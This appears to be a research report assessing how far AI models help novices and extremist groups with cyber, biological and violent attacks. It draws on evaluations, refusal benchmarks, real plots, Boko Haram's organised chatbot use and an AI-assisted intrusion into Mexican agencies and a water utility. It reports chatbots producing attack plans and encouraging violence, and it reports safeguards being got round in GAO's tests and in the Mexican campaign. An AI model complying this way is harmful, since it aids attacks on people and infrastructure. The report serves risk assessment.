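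The newest models are still far from being able to break into any target they are given. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hard challenges evidently aren't always harder for a model than medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". This limit matters more to an attacker who has one particular target in mind than to one who would accept any of a thousand.

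### Two kinds of biology trial

Biologists and AI researchers have run similar experiments because they fear AI could help novices make biological weapons. The results help explain why AI might matter a lot for one kind of attack and very little for another.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. All had internet access, and half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off.

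Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded that the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

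As in RAND's trial, AI helped people make progress without clearly helping them finish. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. AI seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

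Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Kenney's account of tacit knowledge would predict this, since a video can show how somebody holds an instrument in a way that text can't. Besides lacking manual skill, AI users often got wrong technical answers from the models on one of the tasks, so they ordered their materials sooner but didn't order the right ones more often.

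Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result from tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though this comparison probably favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

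The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices must have asked poor questions, ignored good answers, or talked themselves out of correct ones. Their best strategy would often have been to give the model the problem and copy its answer, which is close to what happened in RAND's retest.

Other trials suggest that the age of the model matters as well as the setting. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two controlled trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and the other with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift. A later trial found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also lists a laboratory trial of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Trials have not yet shown that AI helps with laboratory work, but nobody has published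 a large laboratory trial with the models of late 2026.

### Is cyber sabotage like the screen or the laboratory?

Working at a computer does not by itself make a hacker's task comparable to those in Zhang and colleagues' study. Participants in RAND's first trial also worked entirely on computers, but their results looked much more like those from the laboratory, with faster starts and no clear gain in completion. Most tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study ended in an answer, which a chatbot can supply directly, whereas completing an attack chain requires a series of successful actions, which in 2025 the novice had to carry out.

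How much AI helps an unskilled attacker seems to depend on whether it can do the work itself and check the result. An agent can do both with software, often within seconds. It can't pick up a pipette, and it may take days to find out whether cells have grown. The move from chatbots to agents therefore let AI take over much of the hacking that attackers previously had to carry out themselves, but people still have to do the laboratory work. Robots could eventually change that.

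How much AI could help with sabotage depends on what the attackers want to break. Wiping an office's computers can be done entirely from a keyboard. If a model can take over a simulated company network in every run, there is no obvious technical reason why it couldn't also wipe the computers on it, at least in an organisation without active defenders. Organisations without good backups could suffer badly.

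Disrupting a physical process is more like laboratory work. The attacker usually has no copy of the plant to practise on. An agent that reaches the controls may be no better than the pro-Russia groups at predicting what a change will do, and it may not be able to see whether the change had the intended effect. Cooling Tower is some evidence that models can learn to handle an industrial system, but the simulation can be completed in seven steps, so it is presumably far simpler than a working plant. It also responds the same way each time.

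So the limiting step depends on the kind of sabotage. For an attack on an office network, technical skill may no longer be the limit for anyone who can get a capable model to help. For an attack on a particular plant, the model may remove several obstacles but not the last one, though the Colonial Pipeline attack showed that attackers don't always need to overcome it.

Defenders also have AI, and none of these experiments measured what it does for them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this counterbalancing effect, and they call for tests with people actively defending the network. Such tests would be expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so they would differ greatly between a large bank and a small shop.

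Nobody has yet reported an experiment in which novices use current AI agents, with safeguards on, to attack a network that someone is defending. Such an experiment would be the most informative about small groups, but it would still differ from a real attack because the participants would have permission, a target chosen by the organisers, and no risk of prison.

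## Tests of whether AI models agree to help

A capable model is useful to a small group only if it agrees to help. AISI's tests could not show whether models would agree, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Many participants in RAND's chatbot trial did meet refusals. Other testers have posed as attackers to find out how often models refuse. Their results are easy to misread because a model can agree to help and then give a useless answer.

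### A benchmark for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation based in London, published the first results of its counter-terrorism benchmark on 1 July 2026. Its researchers tested 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers to written requests, which covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified. They made each request once and did not follow up.

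According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), about a third of the AI models' answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, so counting refusals by the opening words alone would have greatly overstated how often the models refused.

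The organisation's director explains in Hadley (2026), *Guardrails Under Test*, how the researchers compared the models with web search. They had software run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference between those results and the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine of them gave detailed and technically accurate instructions.

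DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives the overall share of usable answers as 32%. This figure is an average across the 27 models tested, not weighted by how much people use each one. Third parties had stripped two of the models of their safety training, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and everything the stripped versions supplied was usable, the share for the other 25 would be about 27%. That is still high, but most of those 25 are open-weight models, some of them small, and the most popular chatbots are closed.

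Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by the Chinese model MiniMax. Hadley concludes that whether a model is open or closed is not the main difference between safer and less safe models. But the pilot included only four closed models, so it was unlikely to detect a difference between open and closed models unless that difference was very large.

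The subject of the request had a clearer effect. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but about a third of those about some more ordinary weapons, and they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about secrecy and planning. Hadley suspects that developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected. Another reason may be that innocent people often ask about planning and privacy, so a model that refused such questions would be useless to them. Wording also mattered. One change that kept a request's technical content the same raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

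By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests each, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under this strict rule, if 200 of the requests concerned such subjects and a model gave such an answer to one in 200 on average, its chance of failing on that ground alone would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A three-in-five failure rate could therefore describe models that nearly always refuse or models that seldom do. It also can't be compared with the July figure, which was a share of answers rather than of models.

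### Teenagers' accounts and federal investigators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. CCDH researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Snapchat's My AI also refused most of the time. On average, the chatbots gave actionable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence about 12% of the time, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*.

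These rates are much higher than Tech Against Terrorism's, but the two groups used different models, requests and definitions of help. CCDH counted help that someone could act on, even if it was easy to find elsewhere. Companies responded to the findings with quick fixes, according to Particle.news.

CCDH also looked at whether chatbots encourage violence, which the other tests mostly leave out. One chatbot actively did so in seven test cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Encouragement could make users more willing to act even if it doesn't make them more capable. Refusing to help without changing the user's mood is also different from trying to talk them out of violence.

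The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released its own test on 18 November 2026. According to Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, its investigators posed as ordinary users. In the spring, they tested the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid.

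GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four AI platforms produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards in every test and got past them each time. GAO then judged the plans viable based on research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander, that GAO ran the test once on each platform, and that it did not disclose which platform gave which result.

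Four successes out of four is a small sample. If the tests had been four independent attempts with the same chance of success, a chance as low as about 47% would still have produced four successes about 5% of the time. The tests show that a determined user could get such a plan from each of these platforms in spring 2026, but not how often an ordinary person would manage it. GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

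Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and have several layers of protection. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO's Kevin Walsh still concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

### Why agreement is not uplift

Hadley separates what a model is able to do from what it is willing to do for a given user. Ability limits how much help the model can give, and willingness determines how much of that help the user gets. The four tests mainly measure willingness. Uplift also depends on what the user does with the answer, and none of the tests had anyone try to act on one.

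A model that agrees to help can still give a wrong answer, and a novice may not notice. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the models often gave participants wrong technical answers on one of the tasks. An answer can also be correct but freely available, so that the user could have found it with a search engine if the model had refused. Or it can be correct and new to the user but useless without practice, as Kenney argued about bomb-making manuals.

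GAO's result illustrates the second problem. GAO accepts that the information in the plans wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is GAO's estimate, since the test did not include planners working without AI. Faster planning might lead more people to begin, but it would not have made much difference to whoever cut off the power in Berlin, because they evidently managed the planning already.

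Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web search deals with the second problem better than the other tests do. But it compares AI answers with search results, and measuring uplift requires comparing how well people do with and without AI. A better answer may not lead to a better result if the reader gets stuck at a later step.

Hadley thinks a chatbot is more likely to help through many small contributions than through the single decisive disclosure he says critics imagine, one that lets someone build a device they otherwise couldn't. The small contributions might include correcting a misunderstanding, removing a hesitation or just taking the project seriously. He told DW that having a coach is different from finding a manual. When something goes wrong, a chatbot can suggest what to change, which a manual can't do.

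This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a faster search engine, but the benchmark's first run consisted of single questions, so it couldn't measure coaching. RAND's trial and the laboratory trial allowed hours or weeks of conversation, and their results suggest that the chatbots of 2025 were useful coaches for beginners but couldn't replace practice.

Other researchers are more doubtful that AI makes attacks succeed. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI might give a would-be attacker more information faster, but that success depends on many other factors. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but not necessarily more attacks overall. The security researcher Emily Klein sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. She worries more that it could validate someone's grievance and speed up their progress towards violence before they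 plan anything.

The difference between agreeing to help and providing uplift is much less reassuring for AI agents, because a capable agent that agrees to carry out an intrusion leaves the user little to do. For cyber sabotage, an agent's refusal could therefore be the last barrier between a novice and a successful attack on a weakly defended office network. But the tests of willingness are most thorough in areas where willingness matters less. Tech Against Terrorism left agents with tools out of its first run, CCDH tested ordinary chatbots, and neither of GAO's scenarios was a cyberattack.

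### How safeguards work

Developers combine several measures, and most of them depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls.

| Safeguard | How it works | If someone runs an open-weight model privately |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and separate filters may block or delete an answer | The user can undo the training and leave out the filters |
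| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse in how people use the model | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off users who break its rules | There is no account to close |
| Restricted release | The developer offers a model only to selected users, or withdraws it | The developer can't recall copies |

Refusals alone are a weak defence against someone persistent, as GAO's test showed. A model that refused every question an attacker might ask would also leave the people who protect networks worse off, because they ask many of the same questions.

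Monitoring can succeed where refusals fail because it can consider a series of suspicious requests together. A compliance test captures little of this benefit. GAO's investigators did set off alarms, and in some cases had an account suspended. A real attacker who did the same would have left a record with the company, and because most lone actors took few precautions, that record might well identify them. But the record only protects people if the company notices in time and tells the police, and plots by real users are better evidence of whether that happens.

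Restricted release is the strongest of these measures, because someone without access can't misuse a model however they word a request. Anthropic used it for Mythos Preview. To find dangerous abilities before release, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review framework and a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities. Hadley objects that such reviews treat terrorism as part of other categories and don't test how a model responds to someone who wants to commit it. This gap matters less for cyber sabotage than for bombings, because the reviews concentrate on cyber ability.

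### Open-weight models and the delay before they catch up

Safeguards don't stop a person who has downloaded a model and removed them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removing safeguards can make a model less capable.

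Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues argued in 2026 that generative AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do, partly because terrorists prefer technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap, simple and adaptable, and that no company can watch it or switch it off. This seems right for small models but not for the largest. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Hadley concedes that it is too big to run on home hardware. A small group would need somebody else to host it, and that host could in principle check its customers, though Hadley worries that some hosts might choose not to.

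The best available estimate, from AISI, is that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks. Kimi K3's results fit this estimate reasonably well. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in AISI's own 32-step simulation in April. If the two tests were comparable, an open-weight model in July was still behind a closed model from three months earlier. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit security flaws, even before Moonshot AI published the weights later that month.

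The delay gives defenders time while the most capable models are available only through companies that can monitor and restrict them. Developers can let selected organisations use a new model first, so that they find and repair flaws before an open-weight model can find the same ones. Four months may be enough for a large software company. It is probably too short for a shop or a small water company that rarely updates its equipment and isn't protected until it installs the repair. By AISI's estimates, the delay is also getting shorter.

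Open-weight models may already be as capable of helping with planning as the four platforms GAO tested in spring 2026. If the lag seen in cyber tasks also applies to planning, they caught up between about August and November. The four companies' later improvements to their safeguards would not affect someone using one of those open models.

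## Extremists who have used AI to plan attacks

Real extremists have used the same chatbots that gave attack plans to testers posing as attackers. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected examples from Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) covers plots in which generative AI helped someone prepare for violence, but not the use of AI to make propaganda, which is already widespread.

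The study counts "at least eleven" plots but later says it analyses twelve. A borderline case may explain the difference, and "about a dozen" is the safest reading. That is few for two continents over 22 months, but it is a minimum, since police don't always publish what they find on a suspect's phone. One of the most recent suspects is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but have released few details.

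Every plot in the collection involved AI, so researchers can't tell from it whether AI made success more likely. They would have to compare these plots with similar ones from the same period in which nobody used AI. An increase in AI-assisted plots is also hard to interpret. Such plots increased significantly during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), but ordinary people also used chatbots much more. If plotters picked up the habit along with everyone else, the number of AI-assisted plots would rise even if AI didn't make them any more capable.

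Broekaert and Webber keep a separate database of plots from 2025. In an article republished by Small Wars Journal (2025), they describe people using AI to learn about subjects from secrecy to explosives, to create pictures of the attacks they imagined, and to refine their plans in conversation. Of these uses, refining plans in conversation goes furthest beyond what search engines already offered.

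Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is broader because it also includes mass violence without a political cause. *The Handler Was the App*, by former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram, reports that the tracker lists more than 30 public cases linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers all deaths in cases where AI gave some practical help, including any that would have happened without it.

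### What plotters could have done without AI

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he told it about his plan. A judge sentenced him to nine years. LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used* reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, knew of no other case of a chatbot discussing an attack plan when he examined the subject. Hall acknowledged that the lack of AI-enabled attacks could mean the issue was "overblown".

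Chail could have taken a crossbow to Windsor without a chatbot's help. If the chatbot made a difference, it was to his intent, because it gave him approval he might otherwise have had to seek from a person.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 required more skill. Guy Bartkus, who believed it is wrong to bring people into the world without their consent, killed himself and injured four others. Federal investigators accused Daniel Park of helping him. In their criminal complaint against Park, they said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but also that Park had sent him large amounts of material and had stayed at his home for about two weeks earlier that year. Park died in custody before these claims could be tested at trial.

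According to investigators, Bartkus had materials, a place to work and a helper who shared his views. Few lone actors have all three. AI may have saved him some time or corrected some mistakes, but it was probably easier to replace than the helper, since books and websites covered the same subject. Nothing in the complaint suggests he would have given up without a chatbot.

Matthew Livelsberger blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, but as a serving special forces soldier, he had little need for instruction. On the same day in New Orleans, a man killed 14 people by driving a pickup truck into a crowd.

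In September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas went armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that did not exist. He died by suicide three days later. His father's lawsuit, filed in federal court in California, alleges that Google's Gemini had convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, in love with him and held captive, and had sent him to stage a catastrophic accident. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

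Gavalas had no known ideology, so he falls outside most definitions of an extremist. But if the allegations are right, he would have had no plan without AI. Uplift metrics would not capture this effect, because they measure only how much AI helps people do what they already want to do.

These cases mostly support Hall's prediction, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the gains from AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic". He expects the gains to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, since a lone attacker who doesn't know a specialist could use a chatbot instead. But the best evidence of repeated practical use comes from a large organisation.

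### AI in Boko Haram

Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in north-eastern Nigeria, has split into two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). She had been studying the group for almost a decade, but told France 24 that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk.

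Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. One interviewee could describe how AI was used as late as 2025. They said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after operations. Fighters asked how to use captured weapons, fix faulty ones and make explosives more powerful, and what had gone wrong in an attack. One former fighter said his side had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

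Most fighters never used a chatbot themselves. Each faction had set up AI teams, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people. Lower-ranking fighters sent questions to the team or a commander, who sent back the answers. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and ran training sessions, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Trained users could usually get round a model's refusals, and they could ask the foreign trainers for help.

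This is a much more organised use of AI than most researchers had expected. It is less clear how much it improved the group's results. The evidence comes from interviewees' memories, sometimes of events two years earlier, and there are no chat logs or forensic records to confirm them. Former members may exaggerate, or credit AI with something they learned from experience. Interviewing most people more than once helps to reveal contradictions, but it may not catch honest mistakes.

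The foreign trainers make it even harder to isolate what AI contributed. ISS, an African security research institute, also interviewed former ISWAP fighters who attributed advances in the group's military capabilities partly to trainers sent by Islamic State. The same network brought both AI and the trainers, so if attacks improved afterwards, the fighters couldn't have known how much each had contributed.

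ASIS International concludes that the study's findings indicate uplift, and quotes Juelich's argument that several improvements combined to make complex operations possible, which no single improvement could have done. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. These accounts are compatible because an improvement can contribute to an operation without being essential to it. But the study is better evidence that Boko Haram found AI useful than that AI made the group much more dangerous.

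### The motorcycle exercise

After defensive trenches stopped an ISWAP motorcycle assault on a Nigerian army base, the group's commanders, who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film, asked a chatbot how their fighters could do the same. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026).

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In this case, however, the fighters had AI and still learned by trial and error. The chatbot could describe a jump, but the riders had to acquire the tacit knowledge themselves, and nobody seems to have been able to judge whether the plan was sensible.

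The chatbot may not have been responsible for all of the deaths. Ingram writes that the riders filled their practice trenches with broken glass and fire, which would make any error far more dangerous. It is unclear whether the chatbot suggested this. A human instructor would presumably have objected after the first few deaths, but a chatbot could respond to them only if its users reported them.

The exercise may have achieved what the commanders wanted. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that a former member told Juelich "the next time we attacked, we could jump", and Ingram says the fighters took the base. But the AI Incident Database tentatively matches the episode to a November 2024 assault on the town of Kukawa. The match is based on a Nigerian press report of Boko Haram's "decisive defeat" there, which doesn't mention AI. If the match is right, the fighters lost the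 battle even though they crossed the trenches.

### Why an insurgency is a poor model for a small cell

ISWAP is large enough to lose 18 people and to assign five members to an AI team, which a cell of four could not do. It has island bases on Lake Chad where fighters live with their families, and one recent January it killed at least 20 soldiers in an attack on an army battalion, according to ISS. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s. An organisation like this already has weapons, recruits willing to die and places to practise without interruption, so it can act on a useful answer from an AI.

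Most small groups lack these things, so the same answer may be useless to them. For example, learning how to repair a captured weapon doesn't help someone who hasn't captured one. Boko Haram had already overcome many of the obstacles that AI can't remove, so it was in a good position to benefit from help with the rest.

The comparison could also understate what AI offers a small group. Boko Haram could consult experienced commanders and foreign trainers, while a lone actor may have nobody. Even mediocre advice can help someone with no adviser more than extra advice helps a group that already has a dozen good ones. This is presumably why Hall expects lone attackers to gain more. The benefit would be largest for tasks that require only advice or that an AI agent can do.

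Safeguards probably also affect groups and lone individuals differently. A Boko Haram user whose request was refused could turn to colleagues, spare accounts and an Islamic State trainer. Steph Guerra of RAND, quoted in ADF Magazine, argues that cutting off materials and information may be enough to disrupt a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group is harder to disrupt. The study mostly covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024. Developers say their protections have improved since then, but the models have also become much more capable.

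An insurgency that depends on local people can lose recruits and supplies if it kills indiscriminately, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out. A small cell that does not rely on others for food or shelter may have less reason for restraint, although environmental saboteurs usually want public sympathy and would risk losing it.

### Environmental, anarchist and anti-technology groups

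There seems to be no well-documented public case of a radical environmental, anarchist or anti-technology group using AI to plan an attack. Bartkus may come closest, since some fringe environmentalists also oppose having children, but his stated objection was about consent, not nature.

The lack of cases is fairly weak evidence that these groups don't use AI. Security services have focused on other extremists. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the authorities most often prioritised jihadist terrorism, followed by right-wing extremism. Investigators also need a suspect before they can look at a chat history, and nobody has yet identified the people behind several of the Berlin attacks. In the Adlershof case, the suspects have gone to court to challenge the examination of their phones.

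If these groups really do avoid AI, ideology is the most obvious explanation. People who think data centres waste water and electricity, or that technology threatens human freedom, might not want to pay an AI company for advice. But people often make exceptions to such principles. In his manifesto, Kaczynski allowed the use of modern technology to attack the technological system, because he thought it would be hopeless to attack it without any. An activist could easily apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

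Secrecy may be a better explanation. Members of a cell careful enough to leave their phones at home would probably not type a plan into a company's website. They could instead run a small open-weight model on their own computer, which would give them weaker help but leave no record with a developer. Researchers would then be unlikely to hear about it unless police seized the computer.

The best explanation for the arson cases is that the attackers didn't need AI, since Earth Liberation Front (ELF) cells set fires without it in the 1990s. Boko Haram asked AI about problems that were stopping its attacks, and a cell whose method already works has fewer such problems to ask about.

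The three explanations lead to different expectations. If these groups avoid AI on principle, they should avoid it for leaflets and translations as well as for attacks. If they are using it secretly, investigators should eventually find local models on some seized computers. If they don't need it, their first serious use should be for something they can't already do, and cyber sabotage is the obvious candidate. The rarity of arson plots involving AI would then be a poor guide to what activists might do with an AI agent.

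AI may also give these movements a new reason to attack. ICCT cites research suggesting that job losses and social isolation could create grievances, and that AI companies' chief executives and data centres could become targets. Violence against the AI industry could therefore increase even if the attackers never used AI.

### Chat records and referrals to police

Even before AI, many lone actors gave themselves away by talking, but a chat history can preserve what they wanted, and when, in much more detail than a witness could. Investigators used such records after the attacks in Palm Springs and Las Vegas, but the records did not stop either attack.

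That requires somebody to read the conversation in time. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic described automated safeguards and a team that looks for threats. Boko Haram members moved to another account when one was banned, which suggests that account bans alone do little against an organised group.

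In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a young person in British Columbia, Canada, after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in a shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The attack had no clear political motive, but an extremist planning an attack could have gone unreported in the same way.

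With hindsight the decision looks like an obvious mistake. It is harder to say what the threshold should have been, because real plotters are so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A system that detects 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would raise 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct would be

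900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

so a company that reported every alarm would send the police more than a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Human reviewers can improve on this, but they have to separate plans from fiction, research, jokes and despair.

Monitoring was much faster at a Florida school in 2025, when software on a school device flagged a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about killing a friend. Police arrested him, and he said he had been joking. The software worked as intended, but no one can know whether it prevented an attack. The alert came from the school's software, not the chatbot's developer, so the same question on a home computer might have had no consequences.

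Successful referrals by AI companies are harder to find in public because, if police visit someone early enough, there may be no attack, no trial and nothing to report. The Montreal arrest could have come from such a referral, but the police have not explained how they learned of the suspected plot.

Closing an account may also be the wrong response to someone who is becoming dangerous, because the user can switch to another chatbot and the developer can no longer monitor them. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) calls for ways to intervene and escalate beyond refusals and account closures, and for safety tests with longer conversations that gradually become more extreme. Ingram wants families and school counsellors to know that chat logs are worth keeping. He argues that when no extremist group is involved, someone close to the user may be the only person able to notice the danger.

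Even a company that monitors well sees only its own users. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold different parts of the evidence. She proposes a centre where officials and company representatives with security clearance could combine them. This might reveal a plotter who asks one company's model about a target and another's about a weapon. People who most fear leaving a record, however, have the strongest reason to run an open-weight model at home, which the centre would not detect.

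## Intrusions carried out with AI assistance

The extremists in known plots mostly asked AI for advice and then acted themselves, but other attackers have let AI models do much of the hacking. In the best-documented case, someone broke into several Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The case shows what an attacker with no known state backing could do with commercial models that are now about a year old. It isn't evidence that ideologically motivated groups use AI this way, because nobody has established whether the attacker had a political cause.

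### The Mexican campaign

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Live Science. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reconstructed the campaign from material on the attacker's servers, including conversations with the AI models. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that figure presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

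Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that the attacker typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands in response. At about five commands per prompt, the AI was doing far more than giving advice, but a person still had to step in constantly. The attacker also did some of the work by hand, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). RAND's researchers later needed only plain instructions and occasional oversight to get newer models through their practice attacks.

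These records make this case stronger evidence than most. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a group linked to China was using Claude Code for espionage. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed that account because Anthropic published no technical traces they could check.

Safeguards only briefly slowed the attacker who targeted the Mexican government. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report saying that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. A daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article says the attacker got past the models' safeguards within 40 minutes. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, but by then the attacker had been at work for weeks.

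### The water utility in Monterrey

The attacker also broke into a municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help analyse this intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts learned from more than 350 files, most of them programs that AI had written for the attacker.

After getting into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a system that linked the office network to the operational technology. Although the attacker had told it nothing about industrial systems, Claude correctly identified the system's purpose and rated it an important target. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the operational technology.

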